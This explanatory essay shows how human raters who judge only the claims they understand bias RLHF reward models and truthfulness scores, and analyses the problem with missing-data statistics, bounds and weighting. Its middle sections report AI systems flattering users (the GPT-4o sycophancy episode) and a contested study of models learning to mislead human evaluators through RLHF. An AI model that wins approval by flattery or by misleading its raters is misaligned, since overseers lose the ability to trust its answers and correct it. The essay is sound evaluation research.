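# When human raters score only the parts of an answer they understand

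## How answers are rated and what it means for a rating to be missing

Developers of AI systems use human ratings to compare systems and to train them. A rater may score an answer, mark parts of it, or choose the better of two answers. This works less well when an answer contains claims (statements that can each be true or false on their own) that the rater does not understand. If the rater judges only the familiar claims, the others have no rating, and they may be true more often or less often than the rated ones. Statisticians deal with incomplete records using the theory of missing data, whose central distinctions go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

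Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether it is safe to start clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Much of the answer is general advice, such as telling the doctor and pharmacist about every medicine, watching for unusual bruising, and not stopping either drug without asking. The rest is an explanation of how the antibiotic affects a liver enzyme, with the conclusion that warfarin will leave the body faster and the dose may need to go up. In fact, clarithromycin slows the breakdown of warfarin, so a higher dose would add to the risk of bleeding. A rater without medical training can tell that the general advice is sound but can't check the explanation about the enzyme. The form has a single box for the whole answer, and the rater enters four out of five.

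Real answers contain harmful errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, on medical questions, using physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. They lost far more points to omissions than to false statements, but they made one in five of the specific, potentially harmful errors that physicians had foreseen. A lay reader has few outward signs of quality to go by, since the 320 overviews that cited no sources scored about as well as the 3,140 that cited some.

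An answer that is hard to understand isn't necessarily wrong, either. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave highly accurate but hard-to-read answers about cancer drugs. A rater who couldn't follow one of these answers would mostly have left true claims unrated.

### From judgements to a trained model

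Models are usually trained on such judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score one text at a time, from rankings, which put texts in order. Models are commonly trained on rankings. Raters often use a graded scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early work used eight steps and no tie, but still reduced the result to a binary signal before training.

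What remains is a record with four entries: the prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label for the one the rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these records to a hidden score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call the score a reward, r(x, y), which a person inwardly assigns to answer y. The probability that the person prefers answer 1 is then

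P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Answer 1's chance is 73% if its reward is one point higher than answer 2's, and 88% if it is two points higher.

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot establish how good an answer is in absolute terms. In practice, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

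Nobody can observe r, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. Training adjusts this network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all records. The reward model is often a language model with one extra output, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that output usually sits at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) of the answer. The reward model therefore gives the whole page about warfarin, including the parts on bruises and enzymes, a single score.

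Then the developers train the original language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal end point of this process:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)).

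Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, π is the trained model's, and β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. Shapira and colleagues prove from this formula that training makes a trait of answers more common exactly when the trait has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. This applies to truth as well as length. The formula has no separate term for truth, so a correct statement about an enzyme becomes more likely through training only if something in the raters' choices favoured it.

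### Approval and truthfulness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time considers it correct, and what score it gets in training. Developers want correct answers, but they have the resources to collect only the opinions of people with limited time, and they train on an estimate of those opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that, unlike the answers in a mathematics dataset, preference labels are not ground truth, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

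In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such clicks can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

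There is more disagreement about how often ordinary RLHF widens the gap between approval and correctness. Wen and colleagues reported that people's approval rate for a model's answers rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they point out that in the question-answering task the reward model never saw the story the questions were about. The language model saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. When they switched to a newer language model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the same newer model but cut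 the story short again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They did not repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead. But their result is useful beyond the dispute. A judge with access to the evidence can reward correct answers, whereas a judge without it, like the lay rater reading about liver enzymes, can judge only how plausible an answer seems.

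One remedy is not to ask lay people about accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay participants rate chatbot answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians scored qualities including medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay participants scored how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. An overall score or a bare preference mixes these qualities, even though an answer can do well on one and badly on another. For example, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a study of 300 people, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that non-experts considered AI-generated medical answers as valid as doctors' answers, despite the AI answers' low accuracy.

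### Blanks, guesses and partial verdicts

The rater can leave the sentence about the liver enzyme unrated, guess at a rating, or ignore the sentence and score the answer on the rest.

An unrated claim is one for which the rater gave no judgement. Raters can leave a rating blank only if the form allows it. An expert who reviewed 1,000 pairs of answers for *UltraMedical* (2024), a biomedical training dataset, was told to click "skip" when they didn't know enough to choose. An analyst can count these skips and look for a pattern in them.

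A rater who guesses records a rating without knowing whether the claim is true. The claim then counts as rated, and as misjudged if the guess is wrong. These guesses may not be random. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that confident or complex wording leads people to believe a text is true. If so, raters would tend to approve confident technical claims, such as a sentence that names an enzyme.

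Unrated and misjudged claims are separate defects, and an analyst has to repair them differently. A misjudged claim has a wrong verdict in the record. Experts can re-rate a sample to find out how often this happens, but more ratings from the same people will not help if their errors lean in one direction. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an automated judge with a bias towards long answers, where judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise. Unrated claims are harder to notice, because even if every verdict in the record is right, the record can still mislead through which claims got a verdict.

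The rater who relies on the familiar parts has also left the enzyme claim unrated. If two versions of the warfarin answer differ only in that one gets the enzyme's effect right and the other reverses it, a rater who scores the general advice alone will give both four out of five. The score therefore carries no information about the enzyme claim. Yet it is recorded as a completed rating of the whole answer, and a pharmacist who had checked every line of the correct version might have given the same score. If the rater has to choose between the two versions, the choice will be random, and the resulting label won't show that it was.

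According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an analyst of preference data typically has the prompt, the two answers, the label, often a time stamp, and sometimes the rater's identity. These records don't show which sentences the rater weighed. In practice, the line between leaving a part unscored and guessing its quality is blurry, since an impressive paragraph about enzymes may raise the score a little even when the rater hasn't followed it.

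### Why ratings go missing

Whether missing ratings do harm depends on why they are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing, and his question led to a classification of missing data into three types. To apply it to ratings, let T record whether a claim is true, let S equal 1 if the rater judged the claim and 0 if not, and let Z stand for everything the analyst observes about the claim and its rater, such as the topic or the rater's profession.

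Ratings are missing completely at random if every claim has the same chance of receiving a judgement:

P(S = 1 | T, Z) = P(S = 1).

If a server fault deleted a random tenth of the raters' marks, those marks would be missing completely at random (MCAR). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the subject, compares this type of missing data to a weighing scale whose batteries have run out. The analyst has less data, but the remaining marks are as representative as before.

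Ratings are missing at random if the chance of a judgement varies with what the analyst observes but, beyond that, not with whether the claim is true:

P(S = 1 | T, Z) = P(S = 1 | Z).

The name is misleading, because the blanks can follow a strong pattern. Raters might judge nine in ten claims of general advice but only one in five claims about pharmacology. The condition still holds if the analyst knows each claim's topic and if, within pharmacology, raters are as likely to judge a false claim as a true one. A project can also meet the condition by design. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers analysts who use only observed features to choose which AI outputs people will label, so the true outcome can affect the selection only through those features.

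Ratings are missing not at random if S still depends on T after the analyst accounts for Z. For example, raters might judge a pharmacology claim only when they recognise it from the leaflet in the medicine box. Leaflets contain many true claims and few invented ones, so these raters would leave false claims unrated more often than true claims on the same topic. Raters who mark a sentence only when they spot a mistake in it would instead leave true claims unrated more often. Frauen and colleagues describe annotations that are missing not at random as one of the especially difficult problems in learning from preferences.

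The type of missingness depends on what the analyst has observed as well as on the raters. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a scale that fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, which an analyst can allow for only if someone noted the surface. Suppose that raters skip pharmacology more often than general advice and that pharmacology contains more errors. With topic labels, the ratings may be missing at random. Without the labels, the same ratings are missing not at random, because unrated statements are more likely to be false and the analyst cannot adjust for topic. The rater's background can matter in the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a population in which medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers full of jargon, while untrained users do neither. If nobody records who is an expert, the analyst cannot separate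 the effect of the answer from the effect of the rater.

*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) reports that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and defined "missing at random" only for the pattern of blanks that actually occurred in the data. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, as do the formulas above.

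On either definition, the analyst needs to know which values are missing, because, as Seaman and colleagues note, the observed values cannot be interpreted without that pattern. A form on which the rater judges or skips each claim records the pattern. The rating of four out of five for the warfarin answer does not, because the analyst has no verdict on any individual claim and cannot tell whether the rater ever reached one.

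## What ratings of some claims can reveal about the truth of all of them

Suppose raters judge or skip each claim on a form, and every judgement they give is correct. The analyst then knows which claims are unrated, but the ratings can still be badly misleading about the truth rate, which is the share of all claims, rated or not, that are true.

### The size of the error

Suppose we have 1,000 claims from one model's answers to medical questions, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard. Raters judge every easy claim but only 100 of the hard ones. The table gives the full counts, including how many of the skipped claims are true, which the analyst doesn't know.

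| Claims | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, rated | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Hard, rated | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Hard, unrated | 156 | 144 | 300 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The truth rate is 78%. An analyst who ignores the blanks will report the rated-only score, the share of rated claims that are true, which is 624 out of 700, or 89.1%. This makes the model look 11 points more truthful than it is, even though no rater has made a mistake. Ignoring blanks is common elsewhere. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 40% of top economics papers report missing data, and that about 70% of those drop observations as a result.

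The error follows a simple formula. Let u be the share of claims that are unrated, τ₁ the truth rate of the rated claims and τ₀ the truth rate of the unrated ones. The overall truth rate is a weighted average:

truth rate = (1 − u) τ₁ + u τ₀.

The rated-only score is τ₁ itself, so subtracting the truth rate from it leaves

rated-only score − truth rate = u (τ₁ − τ₀).

In the example, u is 0.3, τ₁ is 89.1% and τ₀ is 52%, so the error is 0.3 × (89.1 − 52), or about 11.1 percentage points. The error is zero if raters judge every claim, or if unrated claims are true as often as rated ones. It is negative if unrated claims are true more often, which can happen when raters mark a sentence only if they find a mistake in it.

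Knowing which claims are hard helps less than one might expect. The analyst can score easy and hard claims separately and weight the results by how common each kind is, which gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 84% = 87.6%. This estimate is still 9.6 points too high because raters judged 35% of the true hard claims but only 10% of the false ones. The ratings are therefore missing not at random, even after the analyst accounts for difficulty.

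### Why more ratings do not shrink it

Statisticians are used to errors that fade as data accumulate. This one doesn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of any sample average as a product of three quantities:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of whatever the analyst is measuring, and ρ is the correlation between an item's value and its presence in the sample. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the sample was chosen. Applied to claims, it is the bias formula in another form. In the example, f is 0.7, σ is 0.414 and ρ is 0.41, so the equation again gives 11.1 points.

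The error depends on the number of ratings only through f, the share of claims rated. If the project grows from 1,000 claims to 100,000 and raters keep the same habits, the analyst will have 70,000 ratings instead of 700 and the same error, but the estimate will look more precise. Meng summarizes this paradox as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The usual 95% confidence interval around the rated-only score narrows from 86.8%–91.4% with 700 ratings to 88.9%–89.4% with 70,000, and the truth rate of 78% lies outside both intervals.

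Meng also expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen items that would give an equally accurate average. For the 700 ratings it is about 14, so an expert who checked 14 randomly chosen claims would typically estimate the truth rate about as well as all the raters together. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which he estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

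Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample doesn't include the missing cases. Meng could calculate it for the election because the official count later gave the true result. For ratings, the equivalent is to have someone competent check claims that the original raters skipped.

New ratings can help if they cover claims that nobody had judged before, but the bias may grow before it shrinks. Suppose raters in the example judge another 100 hard claims, and all of these are true because the raters pick only what they recognise. The rated-only score rises to 724 out of 800, or 90.5%, and the error grows from 11.1 to 12.5 points. The extra ratings do, however, reduce the number of claims whose truth is unknown.

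### Bounds

An analyst who wants to assume nothing about the unrated claims can count them all as false and then all as true. In the example this gives 62.4% and 92.4%. The truth rate must lie somewhere between these bounds, and every value between them (in steps of one claim) fits the ratings equally well. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, introduced bounds of this kind for data that researchers observe selectively. For claims they are

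P(true and rated) ≤ truth rate ≤ P(true and rated) + P(unrated).

The distance between the two bounds equals the share of unrated claims, here 30 percentage points. The bounds are not meant as estimates, but annotation projects may fill in blanks the same way, by counting them all as true or all as false. In the example, the first rule overstates the truth rate by 14.4 points and the second understates it by 15.6, so both are less accurate than ignoring the blanks.

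Manski illustrated the method with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 (33%) now had a home. Without any assumption about the 42 missing men, the share of all 106 with a home could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. Manski argued that this wide range is still informative because it rules out very low and very high rates of leaving homelessness.

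The same reasoning covers graded ratings. Chen and colleagues show that if people rate on a scale from 1 to M, the bounds on the average are (M − 1) × P(missing) apart. On a five-point scale with 30% of ratings missing, the bounds are 1.2 points apart. They also restate that the bounds are sharp, meaning that each value inside them corresponds to some possible set of missing ratings, so no calculation from the same ratings can narrow them.

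The analyst can narrow the range only by adding an assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) puts limits on the difference between the outcome rates of unobserved and observed cases with the same recorded features. This difference is the gap in the bias formula with its sign reversed. If the analyst assumes that the truth rate of unrated hard claims is 0 to 40 percentage points below that of rated hard claims, then between 44% and 84% of the 300 unrated claims are true, and the overall truth rate is between 75.6% and 87.6%. That range is 12 points wide instead of 30, but it is only as believable as the 40-point limit, which no rating can confirm.

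Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, by which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Assuming that ratings are missing at random is an extreme case, because it narrows the range of possible values to a single number and no data of the same kind could refute it.

If raters also misjudge claims, the bounds have to widen. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies language models that label items as true or false, but its algebra also applies to people. Suppose raters approve 89.1% of the claims they judge. They could always be right, in which case 89.1% of those claims are true. They could also approve 89.1% of true claims and 89.1% of false ones, in which case their approval carries no information and any truth rate is possible. Adding more raters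 doesn't rule out this second possibility if they might share the same errors. Assuming that raters approve true claims at least as often as false ones doesn't rule it out either, because the two rates could still be equal.

Outside evidence about the raters does help. If raters approve a share w of claims, and an expert check establishes that they approve at least a share a of true claims and reject at least a share b of false ones, then

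(w + b − 1) / b ≤ truth rate of rated claims ≤ w / a.

If a is 95% and b is 80%, between 86.4% and 93.8% of the 700 rated claims are true. The share of true claims among all 1,000 then ranges from 60.5%, if all 300 unrated claims are false, to 95.7%, if they are all true. Most of that range still comes from the unrated claims, so better checks on the raters' accuracy would remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

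### Different truths behind identical ratings

The bounds don't determine how much harm the unrated claims do in practice, for instance when a developer tries to identify the most truthful of three answers with ten claims each.

Answers A, B and C each make ten claims. Raters can check all ten in A, and eight are true. In B they can check only four, all of which are true, and three of the other six are true. C has the same four checkable claims as B, but all six of its uncheckable claims are true. The truth rates are 80% for A, 70% for B and 100% for C, so the correct order is C, A, B.

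Raters who judge only what they can check give B and C identical ratings of four claims marked true and six left blank, so any score an analyst calculates from these ratings is the same for both. Ignoring the blanks gives B and C 100% each, which is higher than A's score. Counting the blanks as false gives them 40%, which is lower than A's. Counting each blank as half true gives them 70%, which is correct for B but 30 points too low for C. B and C score higher than A whenever each blank counts as more than two-thirds of a true claim. Because B and C always tie, no choice of credit for the blanks can rank A below C and above B.

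The rule for blanks therefore determines the ranking, and the ratings can't show which rule is right. A rater who chooses between whole answers applies a rule like this without writing it down. If they prefer A to B because of B's unexplained technical passages, they will prefer A to C for the same reason.

Fitting statistical models of which claims raters skip cannot rule out that the ratings are missing at random, even with a large number of ratings. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for any model in which data are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well.

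The proof splits the fitted model into two parts. The first describes the observed values and which values are missing, and the second describes the missing values given everything observed. Only the first part affects how well the model fits the data. An analyst can therefore keep it and replace the second with the description that "missing at random" requires. The new model fits exactly as well as the original and differs only in its predictions for the missing values.

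Each row of the next table fully describes one possibility for the 400 hard claims, and each possibility would lead raters to mark exactly 84 claims true and 16 false, and leave 300 blank.

| Hard claims that are true | Chance that raters judge a true one | Chance that raters judge a false one | Truth rate of all 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 5.7% | 66% |
| 60% | 35% | 10% | 78% |
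| 84% | 25% | 25% | 87.6% |
| 95% | 22.1% | 80% | 92% |

The row with 60% shows what happened in the example. The row with 84% is its counterpart under missing at random, where raters are equally likely to judge true and false claims of the same difficulty. A million more claims from the same process would not help distinguish the two rows. Some tests are meant to do so, but Molenberghs and colleagues explain that such a test depends on the alternative model being correct, which the analyst can't verify from the observed data.

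Still, missing at random isn't always a bad assumption. Molenberghs and colleagues applied their result to a survey that the Slovenian government ran in 1990, a month before a vote on independence. Many respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would attend the vote. Because the government was going to count absence as a "no", the researchers estimated the share of people who would both attend and vote "yes". The most pessimistic and most optimistic readings of the "don't know" answers gave bounds of 69.4% and 90.4%. Nine models with different assumptions about the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. The models' counterparts under missing at random gave 89.2%, close to the actual result of 88.5%.

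Among respondents who answered both questions, the figure was 92.9%, which is above the upper bound. That can happen because an analysis of complete answers excludes anyone who answered "no" to one question and "don't know" to the other, even though that person could not have counted as a "yes". Partial answers can contain usable information, and so may a rating that marks one half of a compound sentence as false and skips the rest.

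The Slovenian case supports the missing-at-random assumption for that survey, but we can tell only because the vote later revealed the answer. People who are undecided about their own vote may well resemble people who have decided. There is less reason to expect that claims raters skip because they don't recognise them resemble the claims they rate.

### When the analyst has the full text

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows only whether each claim is easy or hard. In practice the analyst usually has the full text of every claim, which changes how the missing ratings should be classified.

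The wording and context of a claim determine whether it is true. The sentence "clarithromycin slows the breakdown of warfarin" is true whoever reads it. For an analyst who observes the full text, the truth of a claim therefore adds no further information, so ratings are missing at random given the text, no matter how selectively raters skip false claims.

Even if ratings are missing at random, an analyst can learn about unrated claims only from rated claims of the same kind. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of claim has some chance of being rated by someone able to assess it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a closely related problem, in which a decision maker such as a judge determines which outcomes an analyst sees. In general it derives only a range of answers. To get a single answer, it assumes both missing at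 random and strict overlap, under which the chance of observing an outcome stays above some fixed positive level.

Full texts make overlap hard to satisfy. Suppose the 100 hard claims that raters judged all appear in some form in the leaflet inside a medicine box, and the other 300 appear in no leaflet. If an analyst records only difficulty, the ratings are missing not at random, since raters judged 35% of the true hard claims and 10% of the false ones. If a second analyst also records whether each claim is in a leaflet, the ratings are missing at random, since leaflet status fully explains which hard claims raters judged. But the second analyst has no judgements of hard claims outside the leaflets. Both analysts have the same ratings and the same bounds of 62.4% and 92.4%, though the first would describe the problem as ratings missing not at random and the second as a lack of overlap.

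The dilemma is familiar from studies that compare people who did and did not receive a treatment. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that researchers often record more characteristics to make hidden differences between the groups less likely, but each added characteristic makes it harder to find treated and untreated people who are alike. They prove that strict overlap limits how much the groups can differ on average, and that this limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows. Text is an extreme case. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) considers studies of how a property of a text affects readers. The full text determines whether it has the property, so the probability of the property given the text is always 0 or 1, and no two identical texts differ in it.

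Reward models constantly face this problem because almost every answer they score is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that preference data contain only a small fraction of possible answers, and that often only one person has scored a given pair. A reward model can still generalise if it represents texts by a smaller number of underlying features, such as topic, style and factual correctness. They say the features must capture everything about the text that affects the reward, and every combination of features must have some chance of occurring in the data. If two features always occur together, the data can't show which of them raters cared about.

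Both requirements may fail when raters judge only familiar claims. Among the claims they judge, truth may go together with familiar wording, and the reward model has no rated examples of unfamiliar claims from which to learn how the true ones differ from the false ones. It will still score the sentence about the liver enzyme by extrapolating from sentences about bruises and doctors' appointments. The accuracy of that score depends on whether the signs of truth in familiar claims also apply to specialist ones. Methods for weighting or filling in missing ratings also extrapolate in this way whenever overlap fails.

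### When a comparison of two models survives

Developers often want to know only which of two models is more truthful. A ranking can be correct even if both scores are wrong, because

difference in rated-only scores = difference in truth rates + difference in errors.

The errors in two models' scores cancel only if both scores are too high by the same amount, and there is no general reason to expect that. Suppose a plain model writes only easy claims, 85% of them true. Raters can judge all of its claims, so its rated-only score is also 85%. The model that wrote the 1,000 claims, here called the technical model, ranks higher with a score of 89.1%, even though only 78% of its claims are true.

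Raters may skip the same share of claims from two models and still produce scores with different errors, because the error also depends on the gap in truth rate between rated and unrated claims. If both models have 30% of their claims unrated, one score might be 11 points too high and the other exactly right. The errors are equal only if u (τ₁ − τ₀) is the same for both models, and the analyst doesn't know τ₀, the truth rate of the unrated claims. The ranking can still be correct when the errors differ, as long as their difference doesn't outweigh the difference in the models' truth rates.

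Without any assumption about errors, the analyst can compare bounds. The plain model's 85% lies inside the technical model's range of 62.4% to 92.4%, so either model could be the more truthful. If 95% of the plain model's claims were true, it would be more truthful even if all the technical model's unrated claims were true. In general, one model is certain to be ahead if its share of claims marked true exceeds the other model's share of claims either marked true or left unrated. When raters skip 30% of the weaker model's claims, the stronger model therefore needs a lead of more than 30 points in claims marked true.

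Few comparisons will pass such a strict test. In the Minneapolis survey, researchers found only 14 of 31 women again, and the share of women with a home could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. For men, the range was 20% to 59%. Manski's method for differences subtracts one group's upper bound from the other's lower bound, then the first group's lower bound from the other's upper bound. The men's share could be anywhere from 45 points lower than the women's to 50 points higher.

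Comparing separate bounds can be too pessimistic, however. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) compares an existing way of making decisions, such as which patients to test, with a proposed algorithm. Researchers see outcomes only for the patients who were tested. Some uncertainty concerns patients whom both policies would treat alike, and for measures such as accuracy it affects both policies equally. Bounding the difference between the policies directly cancels this shared uncertainty and gives a narrower range, especially when much of the uncertainty is shared.

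Suppose two AI answers make ten claims each and share four that raters can't check. Of the other six claims, five are true in one answer and three in the other. The share of true claims is therefore between 50% and 90% in the first answer and between 30% and 70% in the second. Although these ranges overlap, the first answer's share is exactly 20 percentage points higher, because each shared claim is either true in both answers or false in both. This helps when two versions of an answer differ in parts that raters can check. If they differ only in the direction of an enzyme's effect, which raters can't check, the ratings can't show which version is more accurate.

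A ranking can also remain correct if raters skip false claims more often than true ones, provided that they do so to the same degree for both models. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that if the chance that a record is complete depends on the outcome but not on the factor under study, dropping incomplete records generally biases differences in rates but does not bias odds ratios. Here the outcome is whether a claim is true, and the factor is which model wrote it. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) brings together the earlier results behind this rule.

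The odds that a claim is true are the number of true claims divided by the number of false ones. If raters judge a share r₁ of the true claims and a share r₀ of the false ones, the odds among rated claims are r₁ / r₀ times the odds among all claims. When r₁ / r₀ is the same for both models, it cancels from the ratio of their odds, so the model with the higher truth rate also has the higher rated-only score.

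For the hard claims in the example, the multiplier is 35% / 10%, or 3.5. The technical model's hard claims are true 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. Among the rated claims, the odds rise to 5.25, or 84%. A rival whose hard claims are true 40% of the time would go from odds of 0.67 to 2.33, or 70%. The models are still ranked correctly, but their scores are 24 and 30 points too high, which shrinks the difference between them from 20 points to 14.

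This comparison stops working if the multiplier depends on the model. Suppose the rival writes so fluently that raters judge 30% of its true hard claims but only 3% of its false ones. Its rated-only score rises to 87%, overtaking the technical model even though it makes many more false claims. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* lists odds ratios as biased, except in special cases, when missingness depends on both the outcome and the factor under study. The claims compared must also be similar in difficulty, because a model that writes more easy claims will have a different overall multiplier even if raters treat each kind of claim the same way for both models.

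Public leaderboards rank models by people's choices between whole answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a ranking method that doesn't need Bradley–Terry's assumption about how scores turn into choices. The method still assumes that preferences are missing at random given the prompt, and that every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every prompt. In this set-up, a preference is missing if nobody compared the two answers, so a preference from someone who understood four claims out of ten counts as fully observed. A leaderboard could therefore satisfy both assumptions and still rank answers B and C together.

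## Selection models, weighting and imputation

In the 1,000-claim example, raters judged all 600 easy claims but only 100 of the 400 hard ones, which produced a rated-only score of 89.1% when the truth rate was 78%. Statisticians have several ways to correct such a score. All of them substitute something for the 300 missing verdicts, so their success depends on where the substitute comes from.

### Weighting

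Inverse-probability weighting lets each rated claim stand in for similar claims that nobody rated. The analyst sorts the claims into groups, here easy and hard, and finds the share of each group that raters judged. Each rated claim then gets a weight of one divided by that share. Raters judged every easy claim, so an easy claim has a weight of 1. They judged a quarter of the hard claims, so a rated hard claim has a weight of 4 and represents itself and three unrated ones. The weighted number of true claims is

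540 × 1 + 84 × 4 = 876,

or 87.6% of 1,000. With only two groups, this gives the same result as the earlier adjustment for difficulty. If the analyst knows many things about each claim, such as its topic, its length and the rater's profession, the groups become too small. The usual solution is to fit a model that predicts each claim's chance of being rated, and to use the predictions to set the weights.

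Weighting assumes that ratings are missing at random within each group. It also needs overlap, meaning that raters judge at least some claims of every kind, because it can't correct for a kind they never judge. Even with overlap, if raters judge only 1% of some kind of claim, each verdict on it has a weight of 100, and a few unusual verdicts can swing the whole estimate.

In the example, the first assumption fails. If raters had still judged 100 hard claims but chosen them without regard to truth, they would on average have marked 60 true and 40 false, since 60% of hard claims are true. The weighted count would then be 540 + 60 × 4 = 780, which is correct. The actual raters were more likely to judge true claims than false ones, so the right weights for hard claims would be 1/0.35 for true ones and 1/0.10 for false ones, but nobody can calculate those weights without knowing how many of the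 unrated claims are true.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare its results with those of a definitive test, the gold standard (Arifin and Yusof, 2022, *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*). If the definitive test is a biopsy, doctors may order it mainly for patients who test positive on the new test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients test positive, and biopsies of all 200 find the disease in 100. Of the 800 who test negative, only 80 have a biopsy, and 8 of them have the disease. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the new test detected 100 of 108 cases, or 93%.

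Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this verification bias in 1983. For positive and negative test results separately, it takes the share of biopsied patients who had the disease and applies it to everyone with that result. Here 10% of the biopsied negatives had the disease, which implies 80 cases among all 800 negatives. The new test therefore detected 100 of 180 cases, or 56%.

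The correction works if the decision to order a biopsy depends only on the first test's result. In an example that meets this condition, from Alonzo's review in *REVSTAT*, 47% of patients with a positive result had the disease, whether he counted all patients or only the verified ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this agreement no longer holds when doctors also consider other information about the patient. If they order biopsies for the patients with negative results who have the most worrying symptoms, those patients will be sicker than the other negatives. The raters in the earlier example create a similar problem by picking out the hard claims they recognise.

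### Imputation

Imputation fills in a judgement for every unrated claim. The analyst can use a fixed rule, such as counting every blank as false, or train a model on the rated claims to estimate each unrated claim's chance of being true. If the model's only input is whether a claim is easy or hard, it will give every unrated hard claim an 84% chance. That adds 300 × 0.84 = 252 true claims to the 624 already marked true, and the estimate is again 87.6%.

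The analyst should not round these predictions. The model predicts that each unrated claim is more likely true than false, so rounding would count all 300 as true and raise the estimate to 92.4%, the upper bound.

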